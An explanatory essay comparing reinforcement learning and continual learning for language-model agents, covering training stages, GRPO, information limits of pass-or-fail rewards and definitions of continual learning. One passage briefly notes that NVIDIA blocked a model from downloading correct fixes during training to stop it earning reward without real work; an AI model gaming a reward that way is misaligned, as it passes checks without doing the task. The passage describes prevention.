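# Continual learning and reinforcement learning: how they differ, and whether long-horizon AI agents need both

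## How language-model agents are trained, and what happens to them after release

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training that makes a system's rewarded behaviour more likely and its unrewarded behaviour less likely. Continual learning means acquiring and retaining new knowledge and skills over time, with no planned end. Researchers have worked on both for decades. Since 2025 the two have come up together in arguments about AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Companies train these agents heavily with RL before release. After release the agents mostly stop learning, at least in the way they did before, and people disagree about how much that matters.

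### From random numbers to a released model

A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation whose results depend on numbers called weights. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer in the online AI magazine Transformer, describes how the weights start as random numbers and how training gradually adjusts them until the network's responses become useful. The weights hold the information the model has learned, but not in a form that lets an engineer open the network and find a line containing the capital of France.

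The chip maker NVIDIA has published an unusually complete account of how it built one agent model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion weights, about a tenth of which are used to process any one token. The first stage, pretraining, used 20 trillion tokens of text, including filtered web pages, academic writing, legal documents, program code and a good deal of material generated by other models. At each step the network predicts the next token of an existing text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The model learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason this way. The training data also limits how recent the model's knowledge from pretraining can be. The newest program code that NVIDIA added dates from September 2025, nine months before the report on the finished model appeared in June 2026.

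Towards the end of pretraining, NVIDIA trained the model on very long texts so that it could work with a context window of one million tokens. The context window is the text a model can read at once when it produces its next word. Transformer estimates that two million tokens is about 25 novels, so this window holds roughly a dozen.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text, so it may respond to a question by answering it or by adding more questions in the same style. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark paper, defines SFT as training on pairs of prompts and responses, again by predicting the next token, so that the model learns to follow instructions. For an agent, the response is often a whole work session. NVIDIA's training examples include some 370,000 recorded conversations in which another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, types commands into a computer,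 reads the output and continues. Because a model also learns the bad habits in its examples, NVIDIA screened its recordings of software repairs for problems such as editing the code without ever running the tests.

In RL the model makes its own attempts and receives a score, rather than copying examples. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), RL was first used in language models to make them helpful and harmless. People compared pairs of answers, a second model learned to predict their preferences, and those predictions served as the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on an openly published training recipe, replaced the second model with a program that checks the outcome, and called this RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The program might check that a final answer is correct or that code passes its tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls RLVR the dominant approach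 today for reasoning models and agents.

NVIDIA ran reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on a broad mix of tasks, including terminal work, web search, mathematics and office workflows, with 16 attempts at each. It also trained more than ten specialist models. The software specialist received a code repository and had up to 200 turns to repair a fault. A program then ran tests the specialist had not seen, and the reward depended on whether the repair passed. A copied fix would pass just as well as one the model had worked out, so NVIDIA deleted the later history of each repository, which contained the correct fix, and blocked the ways the model could have downloaded it. In the last stage, the specialists taught the main model by scoring every token it wrote in their fields.

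The Chinese company DeepSeek followed much the same order. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion weights, pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. DeepSeek then used SFT and RL to train a separate specialist for each field, and merged the specialists into one model. Outsiders know less about ChatGPT or Claude. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, the leading models go through many rounds of training whose full details their makers have not released. The order of the stages is therefore fairly well documented, but outsiders partly have to guess how much RL goes into the best-known products.

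After release, a model's weights stop changing, and it is usually called a frozen model. Transformer points out that praising a chatbot's answer has no effect on its weights, and an October 2026 Mint column, *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, makes the same point about uploading documents and asking a model to remember preferences. Developers release newer versions after further training on their own machines. They have to take care during this training because a network's earlier abilities can decline sharply if it trains only on new material, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

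Freezing the weights also has advantages. Transformer notes that if every conversation changed them, malicious users could easily talk a model into racism, and well-meaning users would probably wear away its original training. The Mint column adds that developers run their safety tests before release, so the results would apply only to the model as it was when tested.

There are exceptions, mostly small or experimental. Anyone who downloads a model with published weights can keep training it, and Inc. Russia reports that a startup named Trajectory sells a platform that does this automatically, using feedback from the customer's own use. Google Research has a method that takes a model offline at scheduled times to train recently encountered information into its weights. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes this as published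 research that Google may or may not ship. *DeepSeek-V4* lists "online learning", meaning learning during use, among future paradigms.

### What an agent can still change

*Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model). An ordinary program puts the instructions and the history so far into the model's context window. The model then produces text, which may include a request to use a tool, such as searching a folder, querying a database or sending an email. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the context window. The model reads everything again and produces the next step, and the loop continues until the task is finished or a limit is reached. Anthropic's earlier guide, *Building effective agents*, stresses the tool results because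 they let an agent tell whether its last step worked.

An agent's weights are the same at step 500 as at step one, but the text in its context window changes, and that can make a large difference. Improvement that comes from this text, with the weights unchanged, is called in-context learning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts it with fine-tuning, which changes the weights at training time.

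However, a context window fills up, and Anthropic reports that models recall information less accurately as it does, so a larger window only partly helps. One remedy is compaction, in which the model summarises the conversation so far and continues in a new window with the summary in place of the original. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, keeps design decisions and unsolved bugs in the summary, along with the five files it used last. Anything the summary leaves out is gone from the window, and Anthropic warns that the importance of a detail may become clear only later.

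The other remedy is external memory. The agent saves information in notes, files or a database and later reads it back into its context window. When Anthropic had Claude play the video game *Pokémon*, the agent kept maps of the places it had explored, running tallies over thousands of steps and notes on which attacks worked against which opponents. After its context was cleared, it read the notes and played on for hours. Tools can also give an agent information that isn't in its weights, for example through a new database connection.

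Continual learning in current products does not work smoothly yet. *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, an essay on how groups of agents might change the economy, describes it as large collections of text files that software inserts into the context when they seem relevant. Sometimes they are not relevant, and an answer about fruit flies, for example, ends with a remark about the user's job search.

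### An invented example: six months of invoices

A hypothetical agent handles a company's incoming invoices for six months. It compares each invoice with the order, books it to an account and passes it on for payment. In week one, the bookkeeper tells it that invoices from a certain paper merchant carry account code 4100. In week six, the company reorganises its accounts, and the merchant's code becomes 4200. The bookkeeper also expects the agent to get better over the months at spotting errors, such as a delivery billed twice or a bank account number changed without notice. What would have to change in the system for the agent to learn the first code, replace it with the second and get better at spotting errors?

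The agent needs hardly anything extra to use the first code, because the bookkeeper's sentence is in the context window and the agent can apply it to the next invoice at once. It loses the code when the session ends or a compaction drops the sentence. To still have the code in week two, the agent can save a note and read it when an invoice from the merchant arrives. The company could also enter the code in its accounting software, where the agent would look it up with a tool. Somebody could instead train the code into the weights, but that is an elaborate way to store one number. No training before release could have supplied the code, because it was a private fact about one company.

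The agent can record the week-six change with one edit to its note, but that edit can go wrong. If the agent adds the new code without removing the old one, it will later read two codes for one supplier. If it deletes the old code, it may misfile a late-arriving invoice for paper delivered in week four, so the note should also give the date of the change. If the old code had been in the model's weights, further training would have to replace it without disturbing what the model had learned about the other suppliers.

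Notes can hold some of what an agent learns about spotting errors, such as "this merchant tends to bill delivery twice." They perhaps can't hold all of it, since an experienced clerk may sense that an invoice is off before she can say why. To get that skill into the weights, the company would have to record which warnings were right and which mistakes slipped through, then use the record for training. Some of those mistakes might surface only at the end of the year. RL before release could also help. A developer can plant errors in thousands of artificial invoices and reward the model for finding them. The agent would then start out better at finding errors, and it might also have picked up the habit of consulting its notes, but it would not necessarily be any better in month six than in month one.

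### The dispute and its two claims

The current argument goes back largely to *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, an essay of 2 June 2025 by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025). He called the lack of continual learning in language models "a huge huge problem" and doubted that RL fine-tuning would make up for it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) The laboratories were already scaling up RL and continued to do so. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) quotes a manager at Scale AI, which supplies training data to other AI companies, as saying that more than half of its training work involved RL by February 2026, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. That is one vendor's account of its own business, but the published recipes show a change in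 the same direction. The publication Transformer collected reactions to Patel's essay. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with him. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed, which leaves open how much continual learning matters. The researcher Nathan Lambert held that scaling existing systems would yield something indistinguishable from human learning.

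This argument has two main claims. The first is that RL and continual learning are different, so a system can have either one without the other. The second is that agents need RL to do long-horizon tasks, but RL alone is not enough. These tasks consist of many dependent steps and would take a skilled person hours, weeks or months.

The claim that RL is necessary but not sufficient for a capable long-horizon agent can be challenged in two ways. A capable agent built with pretraining and SFT alone would suggest that RL is necessary only for some designs. An agent with plenty of RL and no continual learning that did the invoices well for all six months would suggest that RL can be sufficient. The second kind of agent is hard to identify because sources disagree about what counts as continual learning. Suppose the agent's weights stay frozen and it manages by keeping good notes. *Coasean economics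 of agent swarms* counts such notes as an "explicit" kind of continual learning, while Transformer treats them as workarounds for a system that cannot learn in the purest sense. The claim survives under the first definition but not under the second, by which RL and a text file were enough.

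## What reinforcement learning optimises and how much a reward can teach

The hypothetical invoice agent had to learn an account code and how to spot errors. A program can check either one, so a developer could try to teach both with RL. RL would probably teach the agent to spot errors but almost certainly fail to teach it the code, because of what RL optimises and how little information a single reward gives the model.

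### The objective

An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its next action from what it has seen so far. In a language model the network itself is the policy, because its weights determine a probability for every possible next token and therefore for every complete response. RL looks for the policy with the highest average reward over a given set of tasks. In notation close to that of *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026), a paper on RLVR, the quantity to maximise is

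$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\,[\,r(o, q)\,]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy they produce, $q$ for a task from the set $Q$, $o$ for the model's response and $r$ for the reward. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over tasks and responses. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, $J$ is the model's success rate on $Q$.

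The average covers only the tasks in $Q$, so a model's French could deteriorate while $J$ rises, unless some of the tasks require French. RL uses on-policy data, meaning responses that the model has just produced during training. *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs*, an overview of research on the subject, contrasts this with SFT, where the responses come from a fixed dataset. Developers can also subtract a penalty when the model's outputs drift far from those of a reference model.

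A model has far too many possible responses for anyone to compute $J$ exactly, and a checking program reports only pass or fail, with no hint of how the weights should change. Policy-gradient methods therefore estimate the direction of improvement from samples:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(o,q) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t}) \Big]$$

The term after the summation sign is the direction in which to adjust the weights to make one token, $o_t$, more probable given the text before it. The method adds up these directions over the whole response and multiplies the sum by the reward, so tokens from rewarded responses become more probable. A response with zero reward adds nothing to the update, but it loses probability as rewarded responses gain it.

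### One update with eight attempts

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts. Suppose a developer plants a duplicated delivery charge in an artificial invoice and has the model check the invoice eight times. The model finds the duplicate in two attempts, which each earn a reward of 1, and misses it in the other six, which earn 0.

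The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards typically lie from their mean, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. GRPO gives each attempt a weight, which researchers call its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}$$

Each success gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. These values replace the raw reward in the policy gradient. The update makes every token in the two successful attempts more probable and every token in the six failures less probable. GRPO also limits the size of the change by dropping a token from the update once its probability has moved a set distance from its value when the model made the attempts, if the update would push it further in the same direction.

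Every token in an attempt gets the same weight. If one of the successful attempts checked the invoice date a second time for no reason, the update makes that second check more likely too. Over many groups, these effects should largely cancel, because pointless steps also appear in failed attempts.

A success counts for more when it is rare. If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, it gets a weight of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

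### Teaching an account code by trial and error

Suppose the developer tries to teach the model the paper merchant's account code in the same way. The model has to answer with a four-digit code, the program checks it against the right one, 4100, and nothing in the model's training favours any of the 10,000 possibilities. A group of eight guesses contains the right code about 0.08% of the time. The first success therefore takes about 1,250 groups on average, or 10,000 guesses, and the groups before it have no effect on the model. Training then has to continue, because one update usually makes a response only somewhat more probable and still far from certain.

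The bookkeeper's single sentence does much better, and information theory can put a number on the difference. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one code out of 10,000 equally likely ones takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, and the sentence supplies all of them. A pass-or-fail reward supplies at most 1 bit. It reaches that maximum only when success is as likely as failure, because an answer that one can nearly always predict carries little news. If $p$ is the chance of success, the average information per attempt is

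$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

At one chance in 10,000, this comes to about 0.0015 bits.

| Equally likely codes | Chance that 8 guesses include the right one | Bits from being told the code | Bits from one pass-or-fail guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 90% | 2 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 7.7% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.08% | 13.3 | 0.0015 |

If there are only two possible codes, learning that one is wrong reveals the other as the answer. If there are 10,000, it rules out one code and leaves 9,999, and GRPO discards even that information when every attempt in the group fails. The main difficulty is that the training procedure can only try one code at a time, and nearly every attempt fails. The one-bit limit matters less, because someone who could ask whether the code is above 5,000, and then keep halving the range, would find it in at most 14 yes-or-no answers.

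A blog post, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, describes an experiment close to this case. A small neural network had to memorise one of N values. When its training data included the answer, it needed two examples whether N was 10, 100 or 500. With only a right-or-wrong reward, it needed 19, 129 and 599 attempts respectively. If the curve through those points continues to 10,000 values, it gives roughly 8,000 attempts, close to the calculation above. This is one person's test on a toy network. In a version with language models, only 3 of 120 runs learned the task, which the blogger attributes to the settings.

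### The published argument

*LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025 by Thinking Machines, an AI company that offers tools for fine-tuning, gave the general form of this argument. A policy-gradient update multiplies the direction that would make an attempt more probable by the weight that the attempt earned. The direction depends on the model and the text it produced. Only the weight depends on the reward, so the update can convey information about which behaviour earns reward only through that one number. If the number can take only a few values, it can carry only a few bits, regardless of the length of the attempt or the size of the model. A supervised example, by contrast, provides information at every token.

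Thinking Machines used the argument to predict how much capacity a model needs to store what it learns from RL. One of its runs used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, so at one bit per attempt the model could have absorbed at most about 320,000 bits. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. For a model with eight billion weights, the smallest standard add-on has 3 million numbers, which should have been plenty. In the experiments, the smallest add-on did learn as well as the full set of weights in RL. In supervised training on larger datasets, small add-ons fell behind as they ran out of capacity.

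Thinking Machines states that the bound applies to policy-gradient methods with a single reward at the end of each attempt. An RL method that also trained the model to predict what it will observe might extract far more information from each attempt. One bit is also the most that the reward can provide, and a model that never succeeds gets zero bits.

Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much information a model gains from pretraining and from RL. A token carries at most about 16 bits, and Ord estimates that a model well into pretraining gains about 3 bits from each one, since it can already predict much of the text. For RL, he uses the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on competition mathematics, 12,000 tokens in the first version and 23,000 in a later one, to estimate a gain of less than one bit per 10,000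 tokens. For agent tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, he assumes a million tokens per attempt, which gives less than one bit per million tokens. Overall, he estimates that RL provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining. The upper figure rests on a guess, because the leading laboratories rarely publish how long their training attempts are.

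Longer tasks make the ratio worse. Ord quotes Steve Newman, who points out that a model training on projects that each last a month would get only one bit a month. A developer can reduce this problem by running thousands of artificial projects in parallel, but an agent that handles one company's invoices can't. If the only feedback on its work is whether the books pass a year-end audit, six months of invoices yield at most one bit.

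Patel has also made a version of the argument. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) mostly argues against Ord and Patel, but it agrees with Patel that pretraining must first bring a model to a reasonable success rate. As the table above shows, a model learns almost nothing from each RL attempt until it succeeds fairly often.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also tries to estimate how much computation this takes. Using benchmark data from OpenAI's reasoning models, Ord concludes that RL training needs about 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from 100 times more computation at the time of use. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, cites a larger estimate from Ord, that a gain like that from one GPT generation to the next would take a millionfold increase in RL computation. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the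 inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on RL scaling is thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. Either way, I would not use these figures to support the information argument, since poor returns on computation could have many other causes.

### How a few bits can go a long way

RL can succeed even if it supplies so little information, partly because a large improvement can take very few bits. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) froze a model with 7.6 billion weights and trained only 13 added parameters, totalling 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Training used 7,500 school mathematics problems, with four attempts per problem in each of three passes, giving up to 90,000 verdicts of right or wrong. With RL, accuracy on new problems rose from 76% to 91%. SFT reached 83% with the same 13 parameters and only 84%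 with 120.

The 15-point gain may overstate the method's effect. Another table in the paper gives the untrained model 88.2% on the same test, a figure the researchers took from an earlier study, so some of the gain could come from differences in how the model was tested. The results from training on harder problems are better evidence for the method. Training 13 numbers on those problems raised the average over six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all the weights raised it to 55.2%.

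Morris and colleagues suggest that the mathematical knowledge was already in the model's weights and that the 208 bits mainly changed its style, for instance by making its answers longer. The model came from the Qwen family, which may have seen similar problems in pretraining. A Llama model needed more trained numbers and barely improved with fewer than five. The comparison with SFT is also limited, because SFT used existing solutions and might have done better with the model's own. All of the tests were in mathematics.

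Bridgewater's *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) extends the finding to programming, general-knowledge reasoning and database queries. The investment firm's researchers trained a model with RL and no limit on the size of the change, then trained a small add-on to imitate it token by token and compressed the add-on to a few kilobytes. In all four fields, including mathematics, enough of the gain survived for them to prove that the result beats the original model on new problems of the same kind. The few kilobytes cover only what differs from one trained model to another. Whatever is common to all of them counts as zero bits, as explained in the underlying paper, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). When the researchers skipped the imitation step and ran RL directly on the small add-on, the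 guaranteed accuracy fell by about 15% on average. They think the reward was too sparse. So a few kilobytes can hold what RL teaches, but training on a pass-or-fail reward isn't always a good way to find them.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* offers a reason why the bits from RL should be worth more. Pretraining supplies far more bits than the reward does, but most of them concern details such as the exact wording of a sentence, which rarely decide whether a task succeeds, while the reward's bits all concern success. The essay adds that RL often brings strong gains in as few as ten training steps, and that SFT on a model's own successful attempts works less well even though it has a signal at every token. It gives no data for either claim, and its author calls it speculative, but Morris and colleagues explain their own results in much the same way. When a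 model learns from a worked solution, nothing shows which parts of the solution mattered. With repeated attempts, the features that go with success recur in the rewarded attempts, and the rest average out. Ord conceded something similar in 2025, writing that knowing whether one succeeded is nearly always useful and that much of the text on the internet is not.

I find this persuasive as an explanation of why RL works on mathematics and programming, but it doesn't apply to the merchant's account code. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, choosing the best of eight finished training runs adds at most three bits of information, and notes that this choice can still make a large difference to the score. Three bits about the account code would raise the chance of getting it right from 1 in 10,000 to at most 8 in 10,000. Three bits are enough to identify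 the best run because the runs already contain the ability, whereas the account code is nowhere in the model, so all 13.3 bits have to come from outside.

### Feedback richer than pass or fail

The calculation assumed an agent that guesses from memory and hears only whether it was right. A developer can change both conditions.

The obvious change is to let the agent look up the code in the accounting software. The agent then doesn't need the code in its weights, and RL can teach it to look the code up. A model that can use tools will check the software in at least some of its attempts. Those attempts will succeed more often, so the update will make checking more likely. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) reports a similar gain for small models that search for information before they answer. In one full run, the share of exactly correct answers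 to new questions rose from 9.2% to 35.2%. The agent would also need no new training when the code changes in week six, because it would look up the new code in the same way.

A tool also breaks the Thinking Machines proof's assumption that the text of an attempt contains no information about what earns reward. After a look-up, the text contains the code, and training on a successful attempt makes the model more likely to write 4100 after reading it. I doubt that much of the code would reach the weights this way, because the model already gives the code a probability close to one once the software has displayed it, and training hardly changes a nearly certain prediction.

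Graded rewards can also get around this limit. If the program marks each of the four digits as right or wrong, one guess supplies up to 1.9 bits instead of 0.0015, and a group of eight guesses has a 57% chance of getting the first digit right at least once. RL could then learn the code fairly quickly. But the program must contain the code to mark the digits, so the developer could give the agent the code directly. This objection does not apply to tasks whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as repairing a program or solving some mathematical problems, and RLVR has done well on these tasks.

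Partial credit can also go wrong. In the toy memorisation experiment, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a reward for being close to the right value did far worse than a right-or-wrong reward. The network needed 7,004 attempts with ten possible values, and with 100 it had still not learned the answer after 10,000. The blogger attributes this to the network getting stuck on answers that earned partial credit, though poor settings could have produced the same result. Numerical closeness would also be a bad guide to account codes, since 4101 may belong to something unrelated to paper. In the search experiments, partial credit for overlapping words mainly saved money by reducing tool calls. In one run, the agent went from 6.6 calls per question to 3.4, while an agent rewarded only for exact matches ended at 6.2.

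The reward can cover the steps as well as the result. *KnowRL* (2025) splits a model's reasoning into single factual claims, checks each one against a knowledge base and includes the share of supported claims in the reward. Eight attempts with wrong answers can then earn different rewards, so the model can still learn from them. Training still works by moving probability from attempts with many false claims to attempts with fewer, so the model must first produce the better attempt.

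Text is the richest form of feedback. Patel says that an AI worker needs to learn from "semantic feedback", which for the invoice agent would be a remark such as "wrong, use 4100." The remark supplies all 13.3 bits at once, and converting it into a reward of zero discards nearly all of them. Storing the correction in the model's weights requires another method, such as self-distillation, which trains a model to behave without a helpful text as it would with that text in front of it.

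### Selection among things the model already does

In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), RL improved a model's answers to factual questions without adding new facts to the model. The model had to answer directly, without reasoning first. Its answers to new questions improved substantially, by more than SFT or extra computation at the time of use could achieve. The researchers found that the model already gave the correct answers low probabilities, and that training raised those probabilities. Where the model's initial accuracy was near zero, as on a set of hard questions called SimpleQA, RL was difficult because rewards were so rare.

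I think the information argument is partly right, in that a reward can select very effectively with few bits among behaviours the model already produces, but is a poor way to teach an arbitrary fact that the model cannot guess or look up. How far selection can go is a separate dispute, since many rounds of it might lead a model to solve problems that it could not solve at the start.

This also helps explain why NVIDIA and DeepSeek use SFT before RL. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* makes the same point about mid-training. In this stage, developers train a model on text that resembles the behaviour they want, again by predicting the next token. Ordinary web text contains few examples of agents at work, so a model that has only been pretrained might almost never complete an agent's task. Mid-training raises the success rate until some attempts in a group succeed,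 and RL can then continue the training.

The invoice agent's ability to spot errors fits this pattern. A model trained on a lot of text about bookkeeping will sometimes detect a duplicated delivery charge, perhaps in two attempts out of eight, and RL can make it do so more often.

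## What counts as continual learning

RL before release might make the hypothetical invoice agent good at spotting errors, but the agent would still need its notes to keep up with the account codes. Whether taking such notes counts as continual learning depends on the definition. Researchers use at least four definitions, and only some of them would include this agent.

### Learning a sequence of tasks

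The classical definition comes from research on neural networks. As Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey of the field, describe it, a network trains on one task after another. While it trains on a new task, it has little or no access to the data from earlier ones. After task $k$ it should still do well on everything so far, which means keeping this sum low:

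$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_i}\,[\,L_i(\theta; x, y)\,]$$

Here $D_i$ is the data for task $i$, $(x, y)$ is one example from it, and $L_i$ measures the error of a network with weights $\theta$ on that example.

Continual learning commonly fails in two ways. In catastrophic forgetting, which researchers have known about since 1989, training on a new task changes weights that an old task depended on. In loss of plasticity, long training leaves the network less able to learn the next task. The usual remedies for forgetting are to mix stored examples of old tasks into the new training, penalise changes to weights that mattered for old tasks, or give each task its own part of the network.

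A good score on forgetting means little without a test of new learning, because a frozen model would get a perfect score. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that an agent can appear stable because it has stopped updating, replays all its past experience or has a separate model for every task.

Hou and colleagues identify three assumptions behind the classical definition: learning takes place in a training stage before deployment, its results are stored in the weights, and it works by gradient-based training on supplied data. The definition therefore fits much of what NVIDIA and DeepSeek do before release, since each training stage can damage the results of the previous one. It does not cover an agent's notes. In the debate about agents, by contrast, people like Patel complain about what happens after release.

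### Agents that never settle on a policy

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines continual learning in terms of an agent's behaviour. It treats an agent as a rule that gives a probability for every action after any possible history of actions and observations. This covers agents that learn, since what happens to them earlier affects how they behave later.

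Their definition uses three terms. A *basis* is a set of policies that the agent could switch between. For a neural network, each possible setting of the weights gives one such base policy. The basis *generates* an agent if switching between base policies, in response to experience, can reproduce exactly what the agent does. The agent *reaches* the basis if there is some possible history after which it behaves like a single base policy forever. In symbols, with $\lambda$ for the agent and $\Lambda_B$ for the basis, an agent reaches the basis if

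$$\exists h \;\; \exists \lambda_B \in \Lambda_B \;\; \forall h' : \quad \lambda(hh') = \lambda_B(hh')$$

where $h$ is the history up to some moment and $h'$ is any way it could continue.

An agent is a continual learning agent if the basis generates it and it never reaches the basis. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) paraphrases the second condition as never permanently settling on a single base strategy. A continual RL problem is one in which every best agent is a continual learning agent or, informally, "the best agents never stop learning."

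The definition excludes any agent that settles for good in even one possible history, however unlikely, but it doesn't require a continual learning agent to improve. An invoice agent that used one set of account codes on odd days and another on even days, forever, would qualify relative to a basis of policies with fixed codes. Performance matters only in the definition of the problem, which requires that the best agents never settle.

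### The switching experiment

Abel and colleagues illustrate the definition with a small experiment. An agent moves around a grid that has ten versions, each with its own walls, rewards and best policy. At every step, the environment has a 0.001 chance of switching to another version. The agent can see where it is but not which version is active.

The experiment compares two agents that both use Q-learning, an RL method that keeps a table with an estimate of the future reward for each action in each position. After every step, the agent moves one entry part of the way towards the value that its latest experience suggests:

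$$Q(o,a) \leftarrow Q(o,a) + \alpha\,[\,\text{target} - Q(o,a)\,]$$

The fraction $\alpha$ is the step size. One agent kept it at 0.1, and the other gradually reduced it to zero. Both took a random action 15% of the time and otherwise the action with the highest estimate. Over 250 runs, the agent with the constant step size earned more reward on average.

The other agent falls behind because its shrinking step size makes its corrections too slow. If the target stays fixed, an update with a step size of 0.1 removes a tenth of the remaining error, so 22 updates of an entry remove about 90% of the initial error. Once the step size has shrunk to 0.001, the same correction takes about 2,300 updates of that entry, and the environment will probably have switched long before then. When the step size reaches zero, the table stops changing, and the agent is left with one fixed policy for ten different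 grids. Shrinking the step size makes sense in a grid that never changes, because the estimates can then average out random variation and converge.

Abel and colleagues call the result unsurprising, and they designed the environment so that no fixed policy could be best. The experiment therefore illustrates the definition but doesn't show that real tasks are like this. The winning agent would also do badly under the classical definition, because it overwrites its only table after each switch and has to relearn an old grid when that grid returns. An agent that stored ten tables and worked out which grid was active would presumably beat it.

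### The choice of basis

The main objection to the definition is that the same agent can count as a continual learner or not, depending on the choice of basis. Suppose this better agent has ten good tables and a reliable way of recognising each grid. If every base policy is a single fixed table, the agent is a continual learner because it switches between tables forever. It no longer counts as one if the basis includes the complete strategy of recognising the grid and using the right table, because the agent has settled on that strategy. Abel and colleagues prove that, except in one special case, every continual RL problem stops being one under some other choice of basis, so one could reasonably ask whether the definition has any content.

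They reply that any definition involving learning and convergence probably needs a somewhat arbitrary reference point. They also argue that designers can rarely choose the basis freely in practice. Memory and computing power limit the networks designers can build, and the possible weight settings of such a network are an obvious basis.

*Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), which argues that deployed RL systems should keep learning, describes such a case using a network with 64 weights. If the step size in training shrinks to zero, the network settles on one setting and is not a continual learner, but it is a continual learner if a further procedure keeps adjusting the step size so that it never reaches zero. Few people would dispute the choice of basis in this example.

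Language-model agents are harder to classify because they have two obvious bases. If a developer takes the weights alone, the frozen invoice agent has the same base policy from its first day, which is to read its notes and act on them, so it never learns. If the developer takes the weights together with the agent's stored text, every change to the notes that affects the agent's behaviour moves it to a different base policy, and this could go on indefinitely. Both choices reflect how engineers build agents, so the practical constraints that Abel and colleagues appeal to don't settle which one to use. Behdin and colleagues accept that text in a context window could in principle support continual learning, but they consider it an open question whether a finite window is enough for an agent to explore and to work out which actions led to a reward.

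The word "forever" is also hard to apply to an agent with a six-month job. Abel and colleagues mention variants of their definition that cover finite histories or accept approximate agreement with a base policy. If approximate agreement is enough, an agent whose notes change only trivially would count as settled.

### Learning under a limit on computation

Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, build on Abel's work but replace the yes-or-no test with a quantity to maximise. The agent should earn as much reward per step as possible in the long run, with a limit on how much it can compute at each step:

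$$\max_{\pi} \; \liminf_{T \to \infty} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi \left[ \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t \right] \quad \text{subject to a limit on computation per step}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $R_t$ is its reward at step $t$. If the average never stops fluctuating, $\liminf$ takes the lowest level to which it keeps returning. "Reinforcement learning" in the title means the general problem of earning reward, not a training method such as GRPO. That problem includes training a network to predict electricity prices from labelled examples, with prediction accuracy as the reward.

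Under this objective, forgetting matters only if it reduces later reward. The invoice agent can safely forget the paper merchant's old code once the last late invoice has arrived. Forgetting something useful may even be fine if the agent can relearn it quickly. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a software engineer who has forgotten a programming language and relearns it for a year-long project. An agent can also gain by predicting what it will need; for example, questions about ice cream return every summer. The usual classical test measures performance on all the old tasks, so none of this improves an agent's score.

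The limit on computation is essential to the formulation because it forces an agent to choose what to keep. With unlimited computation and memory, the agent could store everything and retrain from scratch after every new observation, and it would neither forget nor lose plasticity.

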